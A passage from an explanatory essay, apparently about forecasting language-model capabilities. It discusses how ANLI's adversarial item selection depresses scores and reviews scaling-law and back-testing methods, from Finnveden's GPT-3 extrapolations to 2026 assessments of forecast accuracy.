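The percentages in each round add up to between 185 and 201, so an average item requires about two of the five skills. If a model needs both to answer correctly, its score will lag behind its progress on either skill, much as exact-match scores on long sums lag behind per-digit accuracy. But ANLI is quite unlike addition because no single method would solve most of the test.

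These shares are rough. When a second linguist sorted 300 of the items, the two linguists agreed on 72% of decisions about the broad skills. Williams and colleagues give 50% as the chance level, but it is higher for less common skills. For example, two people who each assigned a skill to a random quarter of the items would agree 62.5% of the time.

The fall in numerical items has two likely causes. The later target models had trained on number puzzles from earlier rounds, so writers fooled them less often with such puzzles. Round 3 also used fewer Wikipedia passages, which often open with dates. In the 2020 preprint of the same work, Williams and colleagues report that 39.7% of Wikipedia items required numerical skill, compared with 3.5% of fiction items. The fall in numerical items might help explain why GPT-3, which was weak at calculation, did best on round 3, otherwise the hardest round.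 This is a guess, because Brown and colleagues did not break down GPT-3's ANLI scores by skill.

### How selecting on errors lowers other models' scores

Suppose writers produce 1,000 valid items and the target model gets 900 of them right. The other 100 become the test. Here is how four models would do:

| Model | Right on all 1,000 items | Score on the 100 test items |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 900 | 0% |
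| Close relative, with 67 of the target's errors | 900 | 33% |
| Unrelated model, with 10 of the target's errors | 900 | 90% |
| Random guesser | 333 | 33% |

The first three models are equally good, but their test scores range from 0% to 90%. The scores don't distinguish the close relative from the random guesser.

The ANLI results show the same effect. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, SNLI and MNLI, and tested both on all three rounds. This version of BERT was the round 1 target, and this version of RoBERTa, though not a target, is closely related to the targets of rounds 2 and 3.

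| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa outperforms BERT on ordinary items and by a wide margin on round 1, but BERT scores higher on the rounds written to fool RoBERTa. Both models score below chance on those rounds, so they must share some weaknesses.

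Selection can also keep a whole family of models at chance while they improve. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the test items by real inference. On a share *h* of the remaining items, it takes the same shortcut as the target and is always wrong, because the test contains only the target's mistakes. On everything else it guesses. Its score is then

score = s + (1 − s) × (1 − h) / 3

| Model | Solved by inference (*s*) | Shared shortcut on the rest (*h*) | Score |
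|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Medium | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| Large | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| Very large | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The first three models score the same, although the third can solve a fifth of the items and the first can't solve any. Among these three, the larger models gain points from better inference but lose as many by learning the shortcut. Scores start to rise only when models' inference skill grows faster than their use of the shortcut. Wu and Lo found a similar cancellation between easy and hard questions on other multiple-choice tests.

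In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) lowered capable models' scores to near chance by changing only the selection of test items, not the models. They used a model to filter out the items in the ordinary MNLI test that were easy for it. Most of the models they tested had scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

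Phang and colleagues also tested models trained on SNLI and MNLI on the real ANLI development sets. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better. The version of RoBERTa that the ANLI writers had tried to fool scored clearly below chance. So it is quite normal for a model that handles ordinary inference well to score at chance on ANLI.

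### Is this why GPT-3's line was flat?

The selection effect makes it plausible that the adversarial procedure lowered GPT-3's scores, as Finnveden assumed. But the size of the effect depends on how far GPT-3's errors overlap with RoBERTa's, and the two models differ in both training text and reading direction. Finnveden also noted in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that many of the other benchmarks on his chart contain only questions that some language model had failed. Scores in most of the chart's categories still rose steadily, so filtering against a model evidently doesn't always prevent steady improvement, though ANLI's procedure was more extreme, with human writers and three rounds.

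Small models may also fail at ordinary inference when given only a few examples. On RTE, which was not designed to fool models, only the largest GPT-3 was convincingly above chance. Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and tested it with four solved examples. It never exceeded chance on SNLI or MNLI, whose items were also not written to fool models.

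That is the best reason to think that the smaller GPT-3 models really lacked some ability, though perhaps not inference itself. Madaan and colleagues asked their models to choose a lettered option, and a small model might struggle with that format even if it understood the passage. GPT-3 had to answer with the words true, false or neither, which could have caused similar trouble. Either way, adversarial selection isn't needed to explain the smaller models' chance-level scores. It is more likely to have mattered for the full GPT-3, where it could have held down a score that had begun to rise.

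A natural language processing researcher who commented on Finnveden's post pointed out that GPT-3 never took a fully adversarial test. In such a test, people would search for items that GPT-3 itself gets wrong, test it on those, and repeat this after further training. The commenter thought that even GPT-3's small gain on ANLI might then disappear. It almost certainly would in the first round, since GPT-3 would score zero on a test made only of its own errors. ANLI instead measures how well GPT-3 handles items that were hard for RoBERTa and BERT.

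Finnveden replied that enough rounds of this process could produce questions that would be very rare in normal use. He cared more about when models would outperform people at most tasks than about when people would run out of questions that fool the models. For that purpose, a low ANLI score is weak evidence that a model is far from useful.

### Should anyone use such a test to compare models?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that adversarial selection can reward a new model for making different errors from the target model, even if it doesn't make fewer, because the test contains no items on which only the new model would fail. A developer could exploit this by training on text that the target had never seen. Selection also removes items that test skills the target has already mastered, so the test no longer covers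 everything that inference requires.

In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman went further and called the absolute score on such a test meaningless. He argued that a test like this can target anyone who makes mistakes. If writers collected only items that a certain person had got wrong, that person would score 0%, but nobody would conclude that the person couldn't read. He also warned that misreading these scores leads researchers to underestimate current models, which makes it harder to prepare for the effects of better ones.

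Nie and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that the method works with any target model, so researchers could use a more varied group of models and collect a new round whenever the old one became too easy. A varied group would reduce the penalty for resembling one design, but the test would still leave out the skills that all the targets share.

Adversarial items are more clearly useful for training. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had workers write hypotheses about ten passages over 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after each round. The researchers trained a model on each group's items and tested it on about 1,000 items that experts wrote without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds,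 the items written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's items made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's.

Wallace's result is evidence against the worry that adversarial writing only produces odd, unhelpful items. It does not address Bowman and Dahl's criticism, which was about using adversarial writing for tests, and Wallace and colleagues judged their own models on a non-adversarial test. ANLI's training items have had mixed results against specific shortcuts. Nie and colleagues found that adding them to RoBERTa's training raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed its score on a word-overlap test, which went from 67.9% to 67.4%.

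Phang and colleagues partly defend ANLI as a test. The items were harder for every model they tried, but stronger models still tended to do better. This supports using ANLI to see whether a family of models improves with size, as long as its members resemble the target model about equally. It doesn't support reading a score of 33% as "no ability" or comparing ANLI scores with scores on an ordinary test. Finnveden's chart encouraged both by putting all the benchmarks on one scale.

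### When people disagree about the label

An item can also fool a model because its label is debatable. Suppose half of readers would label an item entailment and half neutral. If the target model predicts entailment, the item can enter the test only with the label neutral, and every model that gives the target's reasonable answer is marked wrong. Bowman warned that the usual collection tools make it easy to settle judgement calls against the target.

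Such items are common in inference tests generally. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of items across several collections were significantly ambiguous. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items on which the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, had been marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in all of them. One item pairs the remark that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit" with the hypothesis that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of 100 people, 69 chose the official label, contradiction, and 31 chose neutral, as the model had.

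It is less clear whether ANLI has more or fewer debatable items than other tests. Phang and colleagues found that automatic filtering with stronger models left more items on which people disagreed. ANLI's verifiers should have removed many of these, and *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) suggests that they may have removed too many. Li and Michael trained one model on ANLI and another on SNLI and MNLI, then compared both with the answers of 100 people per item. The two models were about equally accurate, but the ANLI model was much too confident on ambiguous items, as if its training data had contained few of them. Li and Michael caution that other differences between ANLI and the older collections could also explain the result.

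Two measurements support the view that most of ANLI's labels are sound. Individual verifiers chose the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, close to the 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MNLI. Williams and colleagues estimated that ambiguous items and wrongly labelled items each make up roughly 3–5% of the data. Those estimates reflect one expert's judgement, and a hundred readers would probably disagree about more items. Still, bad labels are too rare to explain why seven GPT-3 models scored at chance.

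### Scores after GPT-3

ANLI scores did rise with larger models. In 2022, Finnveden added PaLM to his chart in a follow-up post, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, was trained on 780 billion tokens, and used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. Finnveden wrote that ANLI "sees impressive gains, though nothing too surprising" if scores follow an S-curve. In 2020 he had drawn S-curves for every category except ANLI, so he was interpreting the result after the fact rather than confirming a forecast.

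In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three Mistral models on the round 3 development set. None of the six had extra training to follow instructions. Within each family, larger models did clearly better. All three Llama models were trained on the same amount of text, so the gain in that family doesn't come from more data.

The best of the six models scored no higher than 70% on ANLI, while the best scores on some of the other inference tests reached 80–90%. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly, as GPT-3 had. One example helped significantly, but there was little further gain after three or four. Much stronger models have come out since 2024, so the 70% figure describes that generation and is little guide to how well the best models of 2026 perform.

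Madaan and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it during training. Its ANLI score began to rise after 250 billion tokens, or about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, a third of what the full GPT-3 used. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored at chance, had used about 2 × 10²² FLOP. ANLI scores therefore start to rise at fairly similar amounts of compute in the two model families, despite their different prompts and training text. This makes it less likely that GPT-3's 40% on round 3 came from a lucky training run.

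### What is behind the rise?

The scores are consistent with an S-curve. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the full GPT-3 reached 0.10 on round 3, and a score of 70% would be 0.55. But nearly any curve that starts flat and then climbs would fit these points, and they come from different models, prompts and halves of the data. An S-curve must also flatten near the top, and the scores up to 2024 are too low to show that.

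A fading selection effect would produce a similar rise. As models improve and their designs move away from RoBERTa's, they should share fewer of its errors, and their ANLI scores should move closer to their scores on ordinary tests. The gap between ANLI and the easier tests in 2024 suggests that the effect had not fully faded, though the gap may also exist because ANLI's items require harder skills.

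The models' wrong answers could help separate the two. Every item has two wrong labels, and the target model chose one of them. If a new model's errors were unrelated to the target's, about half of them would match the target's wrong label. A much higher share would mean that the same things still mislead both models, although a hypothesis that leads any careless reader towards one label would have the same effect. If the share fell as models grew, that would be good evidence that the selection effect was weakening.

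Training on similar data could also have contributed. ANLI's training items are public, and RoBERTa's score on round 3 rose from 22.1% to 44.4% when Nie and colleagues added them and another inference collection to its training data. Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of their own 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models for runs of eight tokens that matched ANLI test items. Nearly every item had a match, probably because the passages come from public sources. Leaving out the items with the most overlap hardly changed the scores.

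This makes simple copying an unlikely explanation for those two models. Llama 3.1 and Mistral's models trained on other text, so the question remains open for them. A search for matching words would also miss inference exercises that teach the same task with different sentences. Madaan's training mix included reasoning datasets, so even their own 70-billion-parameter model may have been trained on such exercises.

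Real improvement in inference has the most support of these explanations, because scores rise with model size within a family trained on the same amount of text, and ordinary inference tests show the same pattern. The selection effect probably made the rise later and smaller than it would have been on a random sample of the writers' items. The length of the delay is unknown because the published test sets leave out the items that the target models got right.

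The highest score a model could reach is also uncertain. Judging by the verifiers, a single careful person would probably match the official labels about 84% of the time on round 3. A model can do better by learning which label most people choose, and if 3–5% of items have wrong or debatable labels, the practical limit is around 95%. Some labels also go out of date. The two *Toolbox Murders* films were 41 and 15 years old in 2019 but are 48 and 22 in 2026, so a model that answers correctly for 2026 would be marked wrong.

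## Forecasts checked against later models

Finnveden drew his chart to forecast the performance of models larger than GPT-3, and he checked it as such models came out. Other researchers have since run similar checks on many more models and benchmarks, usually as back-tests in which they make a forecast from the weaker models only and compare it with the stronger models' scores. Averages over many benchmarks have mostly been predictable, but scores on single tasks have been much less so. The hardest tasks to predict are those on which scores have not yet started to improve with scale.

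### Finnveden's own checks

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* contains Finnveden's 2022 check of his forecasts. Google did not publish PaLM's loss, so he estimated it from the model's size and training data. He then compared PaLM's scores with the S-curves he had already fitted to GPT-3's scores.

PaLM's average score was almost exactly on the forecast line, but its results in individual categories were more scattered. It beat the forecast on SuperGLUE (a suite of eight language tests) and met it on common sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It fell short on question answering, sentence completion and Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to. ANLI's gains fitted an S-curve. Finnveden gave the average little importance because he had weighted the benchmarks arbitrarily. He also thought PaLM was really somewhat below trend, since two years of better training methods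 should have lifted it above a line based only on size and data.

The scaling law behind the chart was a bigger problem. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been training large models on too little text. When Finnveden updated the chart in 2023, he switched to Chinchilla's formula for the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss that more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D) can remove:

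reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, PaLM's limited size adds 0.04 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.19, so more text would have helped it much more than more parameters. Switching to this law was enough to make Finnveden's forecasts more optimistic, because developers who follow the Chinchilla study get a lower loss from the same compute.

He then added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. For PaLM-2, he relied on a leaked report of its size and on tests with only one solved example in the prompt. Its average was again near the trend, but he could only say that its training was worth between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For GPT-4, he assumed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks he used. GPT-4 did better than forecast on one (school science questions), worse on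 two, and as forecast on the last, so its average was also on trend. The GPT-4 result is a weak test because earlier models had nearly solved all four benchmarks, and almost any rising curve gives a similar forecast near the top.

In the two updates, Finnveden checked only one of the three outliers, ANLI, and only with the PaLM models. The seven categories Finnveden commented on for PaLM did not include arithmetic or scrambling, and the four benchmarks for GPT-4 included none of the three outliers. The closest was DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic. GPT-4 did worse on it than forecast, but either skill could have been responsible.

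### Does one gain predict the next?

A 2022 forum post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, was much more pessimistic. It tested whether tasks that improve a lot with one increase in model size also improve a lot with the next. For each BIG-Bench task, it compared the gain from a small Gopher model to a 7-billion-parameter one with the gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter model, and found zero correlation. The correlation was also about zero for MMLU's individual subjects, and when the later step was from Gopher to Chinchilla. With PaLM's three sizes, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second.

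Readers objected that the scores were too noisy for such a test. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so luck can move a score by several points. To see what this does to the correlation, write each measured score as a true score t plus luck e. For three models in order of size,

first gain = (t₂ − t₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

second gain = (t₃ − t₂) + (e₃ − e₂)

The middle model's luck, e₂, raises the first gain and lowers the second by the same amount. If luck is independent between models, this gives

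covariance of measured gains = covariance of true gains − variance of e₂

Noise therefore pushes the correlation below zero. The post's writer answered the objection by arguing that if the scores were mostly noise, the correlation should have been negative, and it was zero. But as one reader replied, a correlation of zero then means there was enough real signal to offset the noise.

The offset could be large. On a subject with 100 questions and a score of 35%, luck has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. Suppose each subject's true gain is the same both times, and true gains differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The first true gain then predicts the second perfectly, yet the measured correlation is zero. The writer reasonably thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time, but the results did vary. The correlation was negative when the comparison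 started from the smallest Gopher models, whose scores were close to guessing, and one reader thought PaLM's gains were positively correlated.

S-curves are another possible explanation. If performance on a task improves quickly over a short range of model sizes, most of the gain falls within one of the two steps, and a large gain in one step does little to predict the gain in the other. Several readers also suggested replacing percentages with log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which spread out scores near 0 and 100%. The writer tried this on Gopher's scores and still found no correlation.

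Gwern's more basic objection was that testing one pair of models on 62 tasks does not give 62 independent observations. If something unusual happened when DeepMind trained the 7-billion-parameter model, it would affect every task. The post is good evidence against forecasting performance on a task from its most recent gain alone, but it doesn't show that forecasts based on a whole curve would fail.

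### Back-tests with more models

In 2023, Epoch AI tested forecasts based on whole performance curves. It collected BIG-Bench and MMLU scores for models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and training data. It then fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores and compared the extended curve with the stronger models' scores.

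Forecasts of overall scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the errors grew with larger increases. Forecasts for single tasks were worse, though still better than chance or a simple baseline. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger ones. The forecasts also required some improvement among the models they were based on, since a steep rise is hard to predict from models that all score poorly.

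The largest errors were most common on tasks with multiple-choice scoring, so strict marking of written answers is not the only reason forecasts fail. This pattern fits the later finding by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues that multiple-choice scores depend on how much probability the wrong options receive. ANLI is a three-way choice on which scores stayed flat for seven model sizes, so it has both features that Epoch AI associated with large errors.

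Two studies of the same data show even more clearly how much averaging helps. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained models of various sizes on several collections of web text for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) and tested them on 46 tasks. They found that the average error over many tasks follows the loss closely. Lourie and colleagues then looked at the tasks one at a time and asked how well each fits the same kind of formula:

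score = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here x measures how well the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are constants for the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks fitted well. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

| Group | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores change direction at least once |
| Noisy | Scores improve, but with a lot of scatter |
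| Trendless | Scores show no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | Scores follow an S-curve |

Sudden improvement is only one of the five groups, so a forecaster who could identify every task in that group in advance would still be wrong about many others. The groups may overlap, however, because a task that seems to show no trend among small models may be one whose scores have not started to rise yet.

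Whether a task counts as predictable depends partly on how researchers test it. Lourie and colleagues examined a second set of models that shared ten tasks with the first. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set but looked trendless in the second, because the second set covered a narrower range of losses. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set and followed a clean trend in the other, and the two versions of the test had different numbers of answer options.

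Small models can also be misleading because they are hard to train well. *Small-Scale Experiments* found no visible scaling law for loss among models of 4 to 34 million parameters when the researchers tried only 4 or 16 training configurations at each scale. With 256, they obtained an accurate law. Errors in predicted loss can carry over to forecasts of task scores that are based on it.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

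Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by leaving out the loss altogether. They work at Apple and ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. In the main series, they gave each model 20 tokens of text per parameter. They then related the accuracy Q on a benchmark directly to training compute C:

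−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the same curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact match, with compute in place of model size. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

They fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Over 12 benchmarks, the error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a test of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school word problems. In another comparison, the direct forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average, while two-step forecasts, from compute to a kind of loss and then to accuracy, were off by 4.4 to 4.7. The two-step forecasts often fitted the smaller models well, but errors in the first step carried over into the second. This counts against Finnveden's method, which also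 has two steps, but he had a good reason to use loss, because GPT-3's smaller models were trained on far more text per parameter than the largest.

These are some of the best results for single benchmarks, but the method avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is forecasting from scores near chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They say that forecasts become reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The training text also matters, since models they trained on general web text without added code and maths did no better than chance on the code and maths tests.

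### The same formula applied to GPT-3

GPT-3's scores can be used to test this method on tasks where performance rises suddenly with scale. All eight models trained on the same amount of text, so compute is proportional to model size and the formula needs no adjustment. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model is the only one smaller than the full GPT-3 that scored at least 5 points above chance, and one model is not enough to fit a curve. On ANLI, none of the smaller models reached that threshold. Under Krajewski's rule, nobody could have forecast the full model's score on either task.

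Without that rule, the forecast depends heavily on which models it uses. The table below compares two simple forecasts of the full GPT-3's score. The first takes the exponent α from the smallest model and the one with 6.7 billion parameters. The second takes it from the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Forecast from 125M and 6.7B | Forecast from 6.7B and 13B | Actual score |
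|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 3 | 82 | 80 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 14 | 12 | 29 |
| Inserted symbols | 42 | 85 | 67 |
| Easier anagrams | 44 | 54 | 40 |
| Harder anagrams | 17 | 26 | 15 |
| Rotated letters | 43 | 52 | 38 |

The long trend, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, predicts scores with errors of 2 to 5 points on the three puzzles where scores improved steadily, but misses by more than 70 points on the two addition tests. This is the clearest sign that extrapolation fails on tasks where scores jump suddenly, at least for GPT-3.

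The forecasts from the last two models are nearly perfect on addition, because accuracy had already begun to rise quickly by 13 billion parameters. But they are 11 to 18 points too high on all four word puzzles and far too low on multiplication, where the steep rise came at a larger size. A forecaster in 2020 had no good way to know which method to use for each task.

The comparison is a hard test of the forecasts, because the full GPT-3 used 26 times as much compute as the 6.7-billion-parameter model, while Krajewski's forecasts extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7. Each forecast also uses only two models, so the near-perfect results on addition are partly luck.

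### Curves with a break

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can describe such a change of slope. If x is model size, data or compute and y is the measure of performance, a curve with one break is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁)

The break comes at about x = d₁. Well below it, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above it, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. Smaller values of f₁ make the break sharper. The constant a is the limit that y approaches. Each further break adds another bracket with its own three constants.

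Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on a collection of scaling data. They fitted each formula to the smaller training runs and tested it on the larger ones. Theirs gave the best forecast on 75% of the language tasks, and the next best formula did so on 10%. Most of the language tasks had fairly gradual curves, including ten BIG-Bench results from models of one size trained on varying amounts of data.

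Their experiment on four-digit addition is more relevant to tasks on which performance improves suddenly. They trained a small one-layer transformer on between 144 and 1,008 sums, with more than 1,000 runs for each size of training set. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 sums. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 sums, well past that point.

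Caballero and colleagues then tested whether less noise would help. They generated noise-free data from the fitted curve, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, but still needed points up to about 415. Points before a sharp break contain almost no information about the slope after it. They concluded that no method can currently extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

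The formula also needs a lot of data. With one break it has six constants, and there are seven smaller GPT-3 models to fit them to. Caballero and colleagues show that seven points were enough to forecast the full model's score on some GPT-3 tasks, but they say many other tasks were too variable and would have needed considerably more. When someone recommended the formula to Finnveden in 2023, he worried that his data were too noisy for it.

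Krajewski and colleagues compared the two-slope curve with their own simpler one. Each was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, and the simpler curve had a slightly lower average error (2.0 points against 2.5). The comparison used tasks that had already begun to improve, where a second slope is less useful.

### Fine-tuning a model to reveal a coming jump

When scores stay flat as models scale, a forecaster needs information beyond those scores. Wu and Lo look for it by splitting the questions by difficulty. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead gave weak models extra training on the task.

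They started from the observation that this training, known as fine-tuning, makes a task's scores start to rise in weaker models. A model that scores at chance with a few examples in its prompt may do better after training on thousands. The more examples researchers use, the weaker the model can be. Snell and colleagues describe each line of scores as flat up to a corner and straight after it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

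L is the model's loss, and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. B is the score before that point, and A is the slope after it. They then fitted a formula for how the corner moves with the number of training examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecast for ordinary few-shot performance uses the number of examples in the prompt as D. The smallest useful training sets often had a few hundred examples, so the forecast extends the formula down to only a handful of examples.

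They tested the method on OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammar. On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which few-shot scores began to rise. At a loss of 2, a difference of 0.1 is 5%, or about one doubling of model size under Kaplan's scaling law. In some cases, they could predict the rise from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

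This is the most direct success so far in forecasting tasks on which models still perform at chance, and it answers Caballero's point about sharp breaks by using a different kind of data. But the forecast reaches only a factor of four ahead in compute, and the full GPT-3 used about 13 times the compute of the next largest model. Even in the best case, someone with the 13-billion-parameter model could not have foreseen the rise on ANLI.

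Snell and colleagues did not test addition, anagrams or ANLI. Their method might suit addition poorly, because small models can learn it from a few thousand sums in the right format but barely learn it in the wrong one. The gain from fine-tuning might then depend more on the number format than on how close a model is to adding without fine-tuning. The forecast also covers only where scores will start to rise, not how steeply.

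### Using scores on other benchmarks

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addressed a different weakness of the GPT-3 record, its small number of models, by combining about 100 public models from many developers. Some developers get much better results than others from the same compute, so a single curve against compute can't fit all these models. Ruan and colleagues therefore placed the models by their scores on standard benchmarks instead of by compute.

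They first collected eight benchmarks for 77 models and looked for a few underlying quantities that explain most of the differences. One quantity, roughly a model's general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mainly reflect reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97%. Within each family of models, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues then used these quantities to predict a new task:

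log-odds of success ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values for the three quantities, and the other letters are constants for the task. Because the formula uses log-odds, the predicted score follows an S-curve as a model's abilities increase.

With so many models close together, scores on several tasks that had seemed to jump turned out to follow smooth S-curves. Ruan and colleagues could predict these curves from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Both results support the idea that some jumps appear partly because too few models were plotted.

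The method still needs some models that score above chance on the new task to estimate the constants. It also assumes that a task depends on the same abilities as the standard benchmarks. That is plausible for ANLI but less so for reversing a word or adding five-digit numbers, where a model's tokenizer may matter more than its general ability.

### Which way recent forecasts have missed

People also forecast benchmark scores by judgement, without fitting a formula. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

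Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd expected the best model to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely difficult maths problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models scored 53% a year before that. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

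Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. He expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace, but it continued at the faster pace. He also underrated small gains at low scores. On a log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%. Someone who looks only at percentages will therefore tend to underestimate progress on a task where scores have just started to rise.

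On FrontierMath, extrapolating in log-odds would have given a better forecast, but how much better depends on the starting point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score going into 2025 as 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 model is included, and the best score for 2025 as 40.7%. A straight line in log-odds from 2% to 40.7% over one year gives about 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Starting from 24% gives only 55%, which is still closer than 32%.

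Some recent forecasts were close. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. Forecasts for two tests of software and research engineering and one of computer use were also right or fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. These forecasts looked about a year ahead. Todd's largest misses came from the following year, when scores rose even faster.

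Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He notes that it described the path its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

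## How to treat such tasks in a capability forecast

When a task's scores stay flat as models scale, a forecaster can drop the task, include it only in an average, fit an S-curve to its scores, forecast a finer measure of the same skill, or give a probability distribution over when the scores will jump.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden combined several of these approaches. He extended most categories with straight lines, but not arithmetic, scrambling or ANLI, which were clearly not on linear trends. He also fitted S-curves, with their steepest point at 50%, to every category except ANLI. He kept all three outliers in the overall average. He thought the S-curves gave the better median forecast but were more likely to be too low than too high, because most categories still looked straight, whereas the S-curves would soon level off.

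He fitted his S-curves for arithmetic and scrambling to data that included the full GPT-3's scores, so the rise had already begun. Hardly any ANLI scores were above chance, so almost any S-curve would have fitted the ANLI data.

### Dropping the task or averaging it

Dropping a task makes sense when its score depends mainly on something other than the skill being forecast. For example, a forecast of how well models reason about text can reasonably leave out the reversed-words task. But the shape of a task's curve is a bad reason to drop it. A forecaster who removes every task that jumps and extrapolates from the rest will predict no jumps, regardless of how models actually improve. This would also discard a lot of evidence, since by Wei's count about a third of BIG-Bench's tasks improved suddenly.

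Averaging these tasks with others keeps the evidence, but the average can be predictable while containing almost no information about any one task. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares single tasks to daily weather, which is less predictable than a seasonal average. Finnveden concluded from his average that GPT-3 was in line with the smaller models and neither broke nor accelerated the trend. That was a fair description of general performance, even though three-digit addition had gone from 8% to 80% between the last two models. Later models' averages also stayed near his forecast.

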